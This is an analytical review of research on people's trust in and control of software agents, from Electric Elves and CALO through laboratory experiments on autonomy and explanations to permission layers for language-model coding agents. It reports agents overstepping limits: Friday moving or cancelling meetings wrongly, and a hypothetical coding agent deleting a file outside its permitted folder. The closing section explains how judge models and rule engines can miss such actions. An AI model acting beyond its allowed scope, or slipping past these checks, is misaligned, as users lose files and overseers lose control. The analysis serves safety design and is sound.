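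Friday also helped choose speakers for the group's research meetings. Each agent submitted a bid of two numbers, one for whether its user was capable of giving the talk and one for whether the user was willing. An auctioneer agent then decided whether to wait for possibly better bids or close the auction and give the speaker more time to prepare. People could watch the bidding and step in. The agents settled five of seven auctions on their own, and people decided the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

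The result of five out of seven is less clear-cut than it sounds. One winning bid listed its user as willing but not capable, and one auction closed after only four of the nine users' agents had bid. Scerri and colleagues saw this as flexibility, and a small group may well prefer an imperfect speaker to a long wait. But the bids came from agents, and an agent had already been wrong about whether its user was willing. The figures do not show whether the chosen speakers or their audiences were satisfied. Four of the seven slots went to Scerri and Tambe, two of the system's designers.

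The day-to-day benefits are easier to see. Group members sent very few emails to announce delays, and they no longer had to email one another to find a speaker. They used the location page instead of looking for people in person. They ordered lunch through Friday so often that the owner of a local Subway restaurant suggested he might have to start marketing to computers. This is good evidence that people relied on the agents, because they kept using them for months while the old methods were still available.

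None of the four failures happened again. According to Scerri and colleagues, the agents still made mistakes, but typically small ones, such as passing a decision to the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. They admitted that users' subjective feedback made it hard to tell whether a decision was the best possible.

Even 700 meetings cannot rule out a rare disaster. If the agents made a serious error in one meeting out of every 230, the group would still have had about a 5% chance of seeing none, assuming that errors were independent. At that rate, a group that held 100 meetings a month, as this one did, would see an error as serious as losing the director's meeting about every ten weeks. The record shows that the second version was much safer than the first, but not that it was safe enough to leave unwatched with an important appointment.

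### Fixed rules, surprises and privacy

Users sometimes wanted to overrule the calculation in advance, mainly to make sure that Friday would bring particular decisions to them. They could do so with the constraints described earlier. Under one constraint, if Friday had already told colleagues whether its user would attend a meeting, it had to leave any further decision in the last five minutes before the meeting to the user. By then the others would have acted on the first message, and a mistaken second one would send them away or call them back for nothing.

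The expected-utility calculation might have led Friday to ask in that situation anyway, but a user could not easily check this. She could state a fixed rule herself and then stop worrying about it.

People did not want to write many of these rules. The ten constraints in the earlier planning test came from all the users together, and no one user could or would write that many. Left to themselves, people protect the few things they care about most, such as lunch, and leave everything else to the agent. Designers therefore cannot count on users' rules to catch errors the users have not thought of.

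Fixed rules can also protect people from surprises. A change in an agent's behaviour can mislead its user even if the new behaviour is better. Suppose a user has learned that Friday always asks before it moves a meeting with the director, so she stops checking her calendar for such changes. Then a better estimate of her arrival time raises Friday's confidence enough that it moves the meeting without asking. The decision may well be right, but she turns up at the old time because she relied on what she had correctly learned about Friday's earlier behaviour. A silent robot would mislead people who expect it to beep in the same way.

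When an assistant learns, its user has to keep up with changes in its behaviour, even when they are the improvements its designers want. A notice of each change would help, but an agent that adjusts itself constantly would produce a great many notices. A constraint is more convenient because, while it is in force, the user can rely on the behaviour it governs, however much the rest improves.

Users felt they had less privacy when their agents monitored their location and continually posted it on the web. Friday needed a person's location to judge whether she was likely to reach a meeting on time, but a policy could have let the agent read the GPS signal and post nothing more than a delay. Movements would still not have been entirely private, because people who learned that a meeting would start 15 minutes late could infer that somebody was not where she should be. Users also worried about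 the security of the credit card numbers that the agents used to buy lunch.

Some people changed their behaviour to suit the agents. They made a point of arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday wrongly treated them as late and postponed the meeting. This was a small burden on the users, although a manager might count the extra punctuality as a benefit. Counts of errors do not include this burden, because arriving early prevented the errors.

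### How CALO explained itself

Friday could tell users little about why it had done something. DARPA's next large assistant project, CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes), addressed that question directly. It combined work from 22 organisations, including SRI International. According to *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems* (2016), CALO eventually led to several spin-outs, such as Siri.

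CALO carried out office tasks by following procedures, some written by people and others partly or completely learned by CALO. A user therefore could not assume that a procedure reflected the organisation's normal practice. *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn*, by McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, describes the Integrated Cognitive Explanation Environment (ICEE), a component meant to help with this problem.

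Their example is a request to buy a laptop. CALO first has to obtain three quotes from three sources, then get a representative of the approving organisation to sign a form, and finally send a requisition to the purchasing department. Suppose the user sees that CALO is working on the approval and asks why:

1. A dispatcher identifies the question as one about a task and sends it to the part of ICEE that handles tasks.
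2. ICEE takes a snapshot of SPARK, the program that runs CALO's procedures. The snapshot includes SPARK's current goals, the procedures that led to them, and the conditions that held when each procedure began.
3. From the snapshot, ICEE builds a formal justification for the statement that CALO is now seeking approval.
4. It chooses a way to present part of that justification, based on the context and the user's preferences. The simplest answer is that CALO is trying to buy a laptop and that getting approval is one step towards it.
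5. It suggests further questions, such as why the step is not finished, when it will be, and what sources CALO used.

The justification at step 3 has three parts. Relevance connects the task to a goal that the user already knows about and accepts, here the purchase of the laptop. Applicability shows that the conditions for starting were met, here that the three quotes have arrived. Termination shows why the task is still running, here because nobody has signed the form yet. Termination may be the most useful part for somebody waiting for a laptop, but McGuinness and colleagues noted that earlier explanation systems, most of which explained logical conclusions, generally did not cover it.

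ICEE took its answers from the state of the program that was doing the work, so its explanations could not easily differ from what CALO had actually done. This is a strength, but an accurate account of a procedure does not show that the procedure is good. If CALO had learned to collect its three quotes from three shops with the same owner, all the conditions would be satisfied and the explanation would be correct, yet the user would have no real comparison of prices. ICEE could also answer questions about where the quotes or the procedure had come from, but she would need a reason to ask.

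### Interviews with CALO's users

In *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (2008), Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton studied CALO's test users to learn what affected people's trust in such a complicated agent. McGuinness and colleagues had already reported preliminary results from scripted interviews with ten users. The interviews also covered what people would ask CALO if they could. All ten users worked at SRI and had used their own copies of CALO for various tasks over about two weeks. Their ages, backgrounds and previous experience with CALO varied widely. They knew beforehand that they would be asked about trust, which may have made them look for reasons to doubt the system.

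Many of those ten said transparency would help them trust CALO. When they could not see the reasoning behind an action, they mistrusted the result. Even results that looked reasonable made them uneasy, because CALO might have reached them by luck or from unsuitable information, so they checked for themselves. This was true of most users regardless of how technical they were or how well they knew the system, even though they worked at the laboratory that was helping to build CALO.

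Many also wanted to know where CALO had got its information (the information's provenance). They said that if they knew the source, they could trust a result with little or no further checking.

The full study identified eight themes that significantly affected users' trust. Glass and colleagues wrote guidelines for designers and concluded that explanations could address most of the concerns. If so, designers should make explanation a normal part of the agent and let people ask about its sources as well as its steps.

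The interviews are good evidence that opaque behaviour bothered people who used CALO for real tasks. They did not show whether explanations would fix the problem, because there was no comparison between otherwise identical versions of CALO with and without explanations. People are often wrong about what would change their behaviour. Explanation also seems a poor remedy for some problems, such as an agent ignoring a user's instructions. The user may be glad to learn why, but would rather the agent followed them.

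The users' wish to stop checking also calls for some caution. A user who knows that CALO took a meeting time from the director's own calendar has good reason to believe the time was there, but CALO could still have read the wrong week. If information about sources leads people to stop checking altogether, they will rely on the agent more even if its remaining errors are no rarer. Besides the reasons for trust that users asked for, a designer has to give them reasons to doubt CALO when it is likely to be wrong.

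McGuinness and colleagues observed that trust usually requires a series of good experiences over a long period, and that it is harder to build when the agent keeps changing. Two weeks is hardly enough time. Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016) measured trust repeatedly in *User Trust in Intelligent Systems* and found that explanations raised it at first, but it then returned to its original level. A study's result can therefore depend on when it measures trust.

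### Testing CALO's time-management agent

CALO's calendar agent was called PTIME, for Personalized Time Management. *PTIME* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2011) describes an assistant that handled meeting requests by email, reserved rooms, scheduled events and learned its user's preferences as unobtrusively as it could.

PTIME left more of the decision to people than Friday did. A user typed a request such as "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim", and PTIME searched for schedules that fitted, moving existing events if necessary. If nothing fitted, it could relax any part of the request, including the time, the place and the people. It typically offered ten candidate schedules, some chosen for their high scores and others for variety (Yorke-Smith, 2018, *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*). The user picked one, and PTIME learned from the choice. The other invitees could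 then accept or propose something else.

Because a person chooses every schedule, mistakes like the cancelled director's meeting are much less likely. Friday could save its user time without being asked, but PTIME's user had to state a request and read through ten schedules to get any benefit, so the result had to be worth that effort.

The project's main test instead measured how much CALO had learned. An independent evaluator drew up question templates, about 60 of them on time management, and chose nine of these for the project's second year. In one, the assistant had to rank several time slots by how well they suited a particular meeting. For a week, participants worked with CALO in a dedicated location so that it could collect data about them. The evaluator then put three versions of each question to two copies of the system, one that had learned from the week's data and one with its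 learning removed. Each answer earned between 0 and 4 points.

Comparing two copies that differ only in learning is a sound idea, and nobody had done anything similar for Electric Elves. The scoring, however, was kind to the copy that had learned nothing. For ranking questions, the evaluator calculated a correlation τ between the assistant's order and the right one. It runs from −1 for a completely reversed order to 1 for an identical one. The score was:

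score = 2 × (τ + 1)

A ranking unrelated to the right answer has a τ of 0, which earns 2 points out of 4. Questions with two possible answers had a similar flaw. If each answer is equally likely to be correct, a program that always picks the first one has a 3/8 chance of being right on exactly two of three versions of a question, and a 1/8 chance of being right on all three. It therefore scores 67% or more half the time, and 67% was already above the target for the copy that had learned.

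Other parts of CALO also affected the results, because they used so much memory that PTIME sometimes responded slowly. People use a slow program less, which gives it less to learn from, so a poor score could reflect the computer's memory as much as the learning method. One of the project's general lessons, according to Yorke-Smith, is that a test of a whole system can be misleading about one of its components, and vice versa.

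The evaluators themselves later made a larger criticism, that the project had paid too little attention to whether the technology was useful and usable. They had trained as technologists and were used to laboratory tests, so they measured the improvement due to learning in a week-long imitation of real life. An assistant could do well on that test and still be slower to use than sending a colleague a short email. Yorke-Smith argues that researchers have to study a system in real use when they cannot reproduce in a laboratory the things that influence people's behaviour. This costs much more because the software must be robust enough for people to depend on, and the study still fails if the software is too hard to adopt.

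### What months of use add, and what colleagues hide

The first version of Friday had passed its early tests, but short trials often miss rare errors. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 200 decisions, a trial of 20 decisions has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a trial of 700 has a 97% chance.

The length of a study matters as well as its size. People must learn what an agent usually does before a change can surprise them, and they start arriving early only after being marked late once or twice. A location page that seems convenient in the first week may feel intrusive once colleagues are in the habit of checking it. Simulating thousands of meetings in an afternoon would not reveal any of these effects.

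Even months of use can mislead when the users aren't typical. Tambe's Friday caused two of the four failures and Pynadath's caused a third, and both men helped to design the system. A designer who lost a meeting with the director could treat the failure as a research problem and work on fixing it, whereas someone in an accounts department would face an angry director and probably turn the agent off. The group's patience made the second version possible, but it also makes seven months of continued use weaker evidence of trust than it would be among people outside the project. CALO's testers also worked for an organisation that was building it, in the case of the yearly test for legal reasons.

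Colleagues know where a system is likely to break and are not always lenient. SRI's staff, for example, were openly suspicious of CALO. But colleagues cannot show how somebody without that knowledge would interpret the agent's behaviour. An ordinary user might think that Friday was confident whenever it acted without asking, while its designers knew that this was not always true.

Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues (2008) deployed a related system outside their own organization, with agents that monitored travel at DARPA. They report in *Beyond the Elves* that the deployment did not go exactly as planned. A single case cannot establish that outside users were the cause, but it is a reason not to assume that a system that works for its developers' colleagues will work for other people.

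The lack of a comparison group is a separate problem. Members of the Electric Elves group sent few emails about delays, very plausibly because Friday sent the same news itself. It is much harder to tell whether they spent less time waiting for one another, since they were also adjusting to new mobile devices and some were taking care to arrive early. The comparison between the two versions of Friday is more informative, but even there the users had gained experience and some had added their own rules.

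A fair comparison would have needed more than ten people in one laboratory. Friday was useful partly because everyone else had one, so withholding it from half of the group would have made it less useful to the other half. Researchers would have needed several groups, with some chosen at random to get the agents a few months before the rest. They could then have compared waiting times, rescheduled meetings and complaints while the later groups were still making their own arrangements.

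## Laboratory experiments on dividing control and on explanation

Laboratory experiments can include comparison groups, which the studies of Electric Elves and CALO lacked. They can also measure separately three outcomes that people in an office tend to report together: higher trust, better calibrated trust and better joint performance (how well the person and the agent do the task together). Each can improve without the others, although designers often expect a single change, such as giving people a say in the agent's plan, to improve all three.

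### An agent that needs fewer commands

Giving an agent more autonomy should free its human partner for other work. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested whether more autonomy also makes the team better. In their computer game, Blocks World for Teams, a person and a software agent each move a figure through nine rooms to find coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. They cannot see each other, and each sees only the blocks in its current room. The person also commands the agent.

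Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology played one game at each of four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the person commands | What the agent decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Each single action, such as going to a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Short sequences, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | Finding or delivering a particular colour | Which room to search next |
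| 4 | Achieving the whole goal | Everything, including which colour to fetch |

The researchers programmed the agent to remember everything it saw and make no mistakes because they wanted to rule out misplaced trust in its competence. It reported when it had finished a command and gave no other information.

Afterwards the students ranked the levels. As autonomy increased, they found the agent less demanding to work with but harder to follow and anticipate. Kendall's W measures how closely people agree on a ranking, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Calculated from the published test statistics, W is 0.48 for how demanding the agent was and 0.69 for how aware the students were of its actions, so they agreed more closely about the loss of awareness than about the drop in demand. They most wanted to play again with the agent at level 3, though agreement was weaker (W = 0.31).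 Fifteen of the 24 thought that the team had performed best at that level, and only four chose level 4.

The effect on speed is much less certain. Average completion times fell as autonomy increased and then rose at the top level, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds between games, while a typical piece of duplicated work took only about 30 seconds. Johnson and colleagues point out that 83% of the students were not at their fastest at level 4, but chance alone would produce a figure at least that high about a quarter of the time. With four levels, 75% would be expected not to be fastest at level 4 even if autonomy made no difference.

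The errors are better evidence that something went wrong at level 4. The person and the agent spent time carrying blocks of the same colour when the team needed only one, and the agent blocked the person's way into a room far more often than at other levels. Players lost ten blocks in all, five of them at level 4, but that is too few to support a conclusion.

The experiment therefore shows that people can prefer a less autonomous agent even when the more autonomous one makes no mistakes and demands less of them. It does not show that autonomy itself harms a team, because the designers deliberately gave the agent no way to tell its partner what it was carrying or where it was going. A level 4 agent that announced each colour when picking it up might have avoided most of the duplication.

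### Interdependence

Johnson and colleagues explain these results by interdependence. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines this as the set of complementary relationships that people and machines rely on to manage the dependencies in a joint activity. A dependency is "hard" if the activity cannot go ahead without it and "soft" if it only offers a chance to do better. At level 4 the block game had no hard dependencies, since the agent could have delivered every block alone, but it had many soft ones, such as knowing which colour the other player was already carrying.

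Meeting one dependency often creates another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who gets a guide dog. The dog makes up for the person's inability to see, but it needs the person to tell it where to go. Similarly, an agent that chooses its own blocks saves its partner from giving commands, but the partner then needs to know which blocks the agent has chosen. Designers who divide the tasks first and think about communication later tend to miss these needs.

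To support interdependence, *Coactive Design* recommends agents that their teammates can observe, predict and direct. Policies can help with all three. For example, an obligation policy that required the agent to announce its choice of block would have made the agent more observable without changing how it chose.

A second experiment suggests how much of this information people exchange when they are free to talk. In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had twelve people play the block game in teams of two to eight. Progress updates and news about where the blocks were typically made up about 60% of their communication, although the teams could have finished the task without either. As the required order of the blocks became more complex, progress updates came to dominate. No team had to play in silence, so the experiment cannot show how much time the talking saved, but it shows that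 people volunteer the information that the level 4 agent withheld.

### Sharing moral decisions

A person may want to keep some decisions because they are moral ones, even if the agent could make them faster. To study this, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, simulated a hospital in a pandemic. Seven health professionals sent each arriving patient home, to a general ward or to intensive care. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. Each participant dealt with 16 patients alone and then worked with an agent under three arrangements, always in the same order:

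1. The agent gave advice and the person made every decision.
2. The agent took the routine patients and passed the moral dilemmas to the person, who could change who dealt with whom.
3. The agent made every decision while the person watched, with no power to overrule it.

Under the last two arrangements, the agent followed rules, in effect policies, that the participant had helped to set. It gave each patient one to three points for the severity of their symptoms. The participant had answered four questions, such as whether to give priority to people under 60 or to people with children, and each answer could add or subtract a quarter of a point. A total of 2.5 points meant intensive care, and 1.5 meant the ward.

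None of these participants felt that they had exercised control by setting policies through their answers, though some noticed that the agent was following those answers. They felt in control when their actions had an immediate effect, either because they made the decision themselves or because they could take a patient back from the agent. Six of the seven liked the third arrangement least, and the seventh liked it only if people could overrule the agent.

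The second arrangement was faster, and all participants valued the option to reassign patients. But most found it hard to keep an overview, since the agent might fill the last intensive care bed while they were considering a patient who needed it. They felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, so interdependence was a problem here too. Participants rated how responsible they felt at 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.58 when the agent only advised, but the group was so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

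Advice was the most popular arrangement overall, though the paper's counts of how many people preferred it range from three to all seven. The order of the arrangements was fixed, so by the third, people had more practice but may also have been tired, and either could have affected their opinion of that arrangement.

The researchers used interviews and questionnaires and did not compare decision quality, so there are no effect sizes for performance. A feeling of control is also a poor guide to actual influence. An answer about age could change the treatment of many more patients than taking back one patient would. People may still be right to want immediate control, because nobody can foresee every case when answering four general questions. For a similar reason, the advocates of policy wanted people to be able to change the rules while an agent is running.

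### Checking the plan or checking each step

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared different levels of user control over a language-model assistant's plan and actions. Each of 248 people recruited online had an agent built on GPT-3.5 carry out six simulated errands: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into a single action. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or replace each action, do both, or only watch.

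At each stage, participants said whether they trusted the agent to produce a correct outcome. Trust in a plan counted as calibrated if a participant trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one.

| What the person could do | Calibrated trust in the plan | Average plan quality (1 to 5) | Correct results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watch only | 51% | 3.8 | 54% |
| Check each action | 50% | 3.8 | 53% |
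| Edit the plan | 50% | 3.6 | 47% |
| Both | 50% | 3.7 | 56% |

Involvement had no significant overall effect on calibration or on the share of correct results. Calibrated trust in the results was 64–66% in every group. But editing significantly lowered the average quality of the plans.

The agent's original plans were flawed for three of the six errands, so a person who trusted every plan would score exactly 50%. Most people did roughly that, which explains the figures near 50%. Across the groups, 75–97% made the right judgement about each sound plan, but only 3–27% did so about each flawed one. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

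The scoring somewhat exaggerates the problem. The researchers counted the plan for the credit card errand as flawed, yet the agent got the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. They therefore scored people as miscalibrated for trusting the plan to work, even though those people had good reason to. The currency errand is a clearer case of over-trust. The agent never completed it correctly from its original plan, but 80–89% of the people who could not edit that plan trusted it.

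The errands also show when a person's involvement helps. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped the second. Checking the actions could not help, because by then it was too late to add a step. Editing the plan raised the success rate from zero to 10–13%. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that broke the user's instructions. Checking each action raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%. In each task, most people still missed the error.

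The agent's original plan for the alarm was perfect, so editing could only make it worse. When people could edit the plan, the success rate fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. The harm from editing may have been somewhat greater, because the researchers excluded four participants for producing more than three low-quality plans.

Planning increased participants' mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and checking actions increased their effort. Both made them less confident. Neither significantly affected the trust they reported in a questionnaire at the end. That trust depended much more on what participants were like before the experiment, and its correlation with their general tendency to trust automation was 0.70.

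He et al. conclude that designers should fit people's involvement to the task and the user instead of fixing it in advance. Their results support this, but the advice is hard to follow because someone has to know beforehand where the agent is likely to be wrong. A policy that requires approval of every plan relies on people to recognise bad ones, which the participants usually could not do.

### Showing operators the agent's reasoning

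Displays that reveal an agent's reasoning are meant to make bad plans easier to recognise. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants played the operator of several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a second-best one, and the operator gave the orders. Every participant worked with three levels of transparency. The basic display showed the plans, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also showed its uncertainty. Greater transparency improved performance without drawbacks such as a heavier workload.

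Related experiments used interfaces built on Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, a model in which operators need to know what an agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) covers two such interfaces, one for infantry soldiers working with a ground robot and one for managing a team of robotic vehicles. As transparency increased, the teams performed better and people's trust became better calibrated. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports on two studies in which transparency raised trust, but adding information about uncertainty to the display did not raise it further.

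A good display should produce that last result. Information about uncertainty should make people trust some recommendations less, so if it had only kept raising their trust, it would probably have been reassuring them without informing them. The result also shows why designers should not judge a display by trust ratings alone, since by that measure the uncertainty information would seem to have added nothing.

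These experiments are more encouraging than *Plan-Then-Execute*, perhaps partly because the tasks differed. An operator who has two plans and the reasons for each can compare them, whereas someone with a single tidy list of steps has to imagine what is missing. The displays also showed information that the designers had chosen for one kind of decision. A language model can write an explanation for almost any decision, but nobody has worked out beforehand what the user needs to know about each one.

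### Explanations that people value but do not read

CALO's users had said that explanations would help them trust it, and the health professionals in the triage study all agreed that explanations were important. But they hardly read the explanations while working, because the text took too long to read. One participant watching the fully autonomous agent said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients."

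Participants most often opened an explanation because the agent had disagreed with them. This is a reasonable way to save time, since a disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong. But it misses cases where both make the same mistake, and participants treated agreement as confirmation.

When the advice differed from their own opinion, many participants changed their minds. They thought it represented what doctors in general would do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best." Van der Waa and colleagues had actually based the advice on the choices of ten non-experts. One line about where the advice came from would probably have helped these participants more than a detailed account of which symptoms had influenced it. It would also have given them a reason to check the advice more, whereas CALO's users had hoped to check less.

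### How trust changes within a session

Most experiments measure trust once, at the end. Holliday and colleagues measured it repeatedly while people worked and found, as mentioned in connection with CALO, that trust rose with explanations and then returned to its starting level. Fifteen postgraduate students and university staff spent 60 to 90 minutes using AutoCoder, a program that labels passages of an interview transcript by topic. One group saw which words had led to each label, and the other did not. At regular intervals, the program prompted them to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they trusted it to help with the rest of the transcript.

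Trust peaked towards the middle of the session among people who saw explanations, but declined among those who did not. People who saw explanations commented on how good the labels were, and one said towards the end that he had become "a bit optimistic" about the program. People without explanations complained that they could not tell how the program made its decisions.

There is little evidence for these patterns. The published curves show four people, two from each group, whom the researchers chose because their comments were the most informative. Across all 15 people, explanations made no statistically significant difference to overall trust.

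The experiment is still useful because it raises the question of whether trust rose and fell with the program's accuracy. If AutoCoder's labels got better and then worse, the people with explanations were adjusting their trust sensibly, and it was right for their trust to return to its starting level. If the labels kept improving, their trust fell when it should have risen. A record of the program's accuracy at each measurement would have shown which happened, but Holliday and colleagues do not compare trust with accuracy.

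### Seven kinds of explanation

A larger experiment tested whether the kind of explanation matters. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 286 people online to answer common-sense questions about short stories, such as what an imaginary person would probably do next. An agent suggested an answer to each of 14 questions and was wrong on five. One group got no explanation. Each of the other seven got a different kind:

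- a sentence naming the most relevant detail in the story
- a sentence describing how the story would have to change for another answer to be likelier
- a flow chart of true-or-false checks
- a table with the probability of each answer
- a sentence giving the share of experts who had chosen each answer
- three similar cases with their answers
- a score for the relevance of each detail

The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves. When the suggestion was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer.

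People did find some explanations clearer than others. On a 30-item questionnaire about how understandable and usable the explanations were, the table of probabilities scored lower than every other kind, by 0.6 to 1.1 standard deviations. Only the sentences about how the story would have to change scored significantly higher than no explanation, by 0.7 standard deviations.

Despite these differences, the kind of explanation had no significant effect on trust, on how often people accepted right or wrong suggestions, on how many questions they got right or on how long they took. Four of the seven agents that gave explanations had slightly lower average trust scores than the agent that gave none.

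Across individuals, however, people who rated the explanations as clearer also trusted the agent more (a correlation of 0.56) and answered slightly more questions correctly (0.15). Silva and colleagues take this as a sign that explainability improves performance, but the experiment gives little support for that reading. It assigned explanations at random, so if clearer explanations had caused much more trust, the groups that got them should have trusted the agent more. The correlation more likely arises because some people are generally more favourable to such agents and rate them highly on every questionnaire.

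The experiment could have missed moderate effects. With about 36 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least two-thirds of a standard deviation. The design also made calibration unusually difficult. The researchers told people that a different agent was advising them on each question, so they had no reason to learn how reliable any one agent was.

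If no single kind of explanation works for everyone, an agent might adapt its explanations to the person. *Tailoring User-Aware Agent Explanations to Properly Align Human Trust* (Vogel, 2022), a bachelor's thesis, tested this with 26 people in an eight-minute search-and-rescue game. The agent estimated a person's trust from how many of its suggestions they ignored, and explained more when the estimate was low. It did no better than an agent that chose among the same explanations at random. Its estimates correlated at only 0.19 with the trust people reported, so it was often adapting to something else. The method is also flawed in principle, because it treats low trust as something to correct even when the agent's suggestions deserve to be ignored.

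### How a persuasive explanation can mislead

An explanation improves calibration only if it looks different when the agent is wrong. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time and gives a clear, orderly explanation with 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing such an explanation should raise a person's confidence in the answer from 70% to 71%. If the agent gave one with only 30% of its wrong answers, confidence should rise to 88%.

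People tend to take clarity and order as signs of competence instead of doing this calculation. That is often reasonable with human experts, who find it hard to explain fluently what they do not understand, but a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* suggests that people trusted its flawed plans because they were as neatly numbered as the sound ones.

In a hypothetical example, an agent gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right. Whenever the person working with it rejects an answer, she works out her own and is right half the time.

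| Explanation | Right answers she accepts | Wrong answers she accepts | Final answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 74 |
| Persuasive | 68 of 70 | 26 of 30 | 71 |
| Informative | 66 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance from 72 answers to 94 but makes the final answers worse. She now behaves as if the agent were right 94% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. Researchers who measured only acceptance would consider this explanation a great success. They would also find no effect from the informative explanation, which leaves acceptance at 72 but produces the best answers by a clear margin.

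The average score for joint performance can also hide a loss of calibration. If the agent were right 90% of the time and people responded to its explanations in the same way, the persuasive explanation would make about three more of every 100 final answers correct. People would still accept 87% of the agent's errors. That trade-off might be worthwhile in office work, but not where a single error can kill someone.

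Designers can make explanations more informative by including details that tend to change when the agent is wrong, such as the source of the advice, the agent's uncertainty and the best alternative. A fluent argument for the chosen answer is less informative in this way. None of these details is foolproof. For example, an agent may misjudge its own uncertainty.

### Short tasks, novices and low stakes

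A sceptic could accept all these results and still doubt that they say much about trained operators with real responsibilities. The participants had little time with the agents and almost nothing to lose:

| Experiment | Participants | Time | What a mistake cost them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johnson and colleagues | 24 students | Four games of 10 to 14 minutes on average | Time in a game |
| van der Waa and colleagues | 7 health professionals | About two hours | Harm to imaginary patients |
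| He and colleagues | 248 online workers | 30 to 40 minutes | A bonus of £0.05 |
| Holliday and colleagues | 15 students and university staff | 60 to 90 minutes | A wrong label on a transcript |
| Silva and colleagues | 286 online workers | About 25 minutes | A lower score in a quiz |

Low stakes matter most for the finding that people approved flawed plans. The workers in *Plan-Then-Execute* earned £8.10 an hour, so a five-pence bonus was worth 22 seconds of their time. Anyone who expected to need longer than that to check a plan had little financial reason to do it. People using an agent to pay their own credit card bill would presumably check more carefully, so the share who trust its plan could be much lower than the 80–89% who trusted the currency plan in the experiment.

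Participants' inexperience is a less convincing reason to dismiss the results. The health professionals were experts in a simulation that they rated about 76 out of 100 for realism, and they still skipped explanations and deferred to advice from non-experts. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people with more experience of automatic assistants had slightly worse calibrated trust in the assistant's results (correlation −0.20). However, none of these experiments trained people in how a particular agent fails, which is different from familiarity with assistants.

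Longer use could change the results in either direction. An operator who has worked with the same agent for months may know which of its recommendations to doubt, an advantage that Silva and colleagues deliberately removed. Or the operator may have seen so many good recommendations that they no longer check them carefully. An effect may also not carry over at all. Daphne-AT saved people time in the laboratory, but the saving was not significant among trained crews.

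GPT-3.5 made many errors that the models of 2026 would avoid, so trusting every plan would do a user less harm today. But the remaining errors are likely to be in places that neither the model nor the user checks, and people who rarely see errors get little practice in catching them.

The objection is strong for flight controllers and astronauts, who have training, procedures and colleagues who check their work, so a quiz with online workers is weak evidence about them. The objection is weaker for most people who use a language-model assistant, because they have none of these. They give the assistant a few minutes of divided attention and approve a plan that looks fine, much as the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* did.

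## Policies in today's language-model agents: product surveys and compliance tests

People who approve an agent's plan because it looks fine need rules that work even when they aren't paying close attention. In a language-model agent, such rules can be written into the model's instructions, applied by a second model that judges its actions, checked by a rule engine at each action, or enforced by the operating system. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) ranks these options in roughly that order, from least to most reliable.

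Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder and sets one policy, that the agent may change files only inside that folder. The agent finds an old spreadsheet in a neighbouring folder, assumes it is a leftover and tries to delete it. The agent has misjudged the scope of its task, even though nobody has attacked it. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists changes outside the intended task among the threats that an agent's permission system must handle.

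### One deletion, checked in four places

The easiest place to put the policy is a file of plain-English instructions that the model is trusted to follow, an arrangement called self-compliance. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, and the code editor Cursor has similar files. If the model applies the rule, it never proposes the deletion. If it overlooks the rule, or decides that the spreadsheet is part of the project, nothing else protects the spreadsheet.

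A second model can review the deletion before it happens. It receives the proposed action, the user's request and the rule, and returns yes or no. It can take meaning into account, for example that the user asked for one folder to be tidied and that somebody edited the spreadsheet last week. But it can also make mistakes, and it has only the information the software gives it. If its input leaves out the folder in which the command will run, it cannot determine where the file is.

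A rule engine is an ordinary program that checks each tool call, the structured request a model sends to the surrounding software to perform an action. It reads the action and the file's location from the call and refuses the call if the file is outside the permitted folder. The same call always gets the same result. However, this check works only if the call includes the location. If the agent runs a clean-up script instead, the call may contain only the script's name, not the locations of the files the script will delete.

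Operating-system limits apply whatever form a tool call takes. Claude Code can run commands in a process that may write only to certain folders, so the system blocks any program in that process from deleting a spreadsheet elsewhere. But the operating system has no information about the user's purposes, so it would let the agent delete the only copy of a report inside the project folder.

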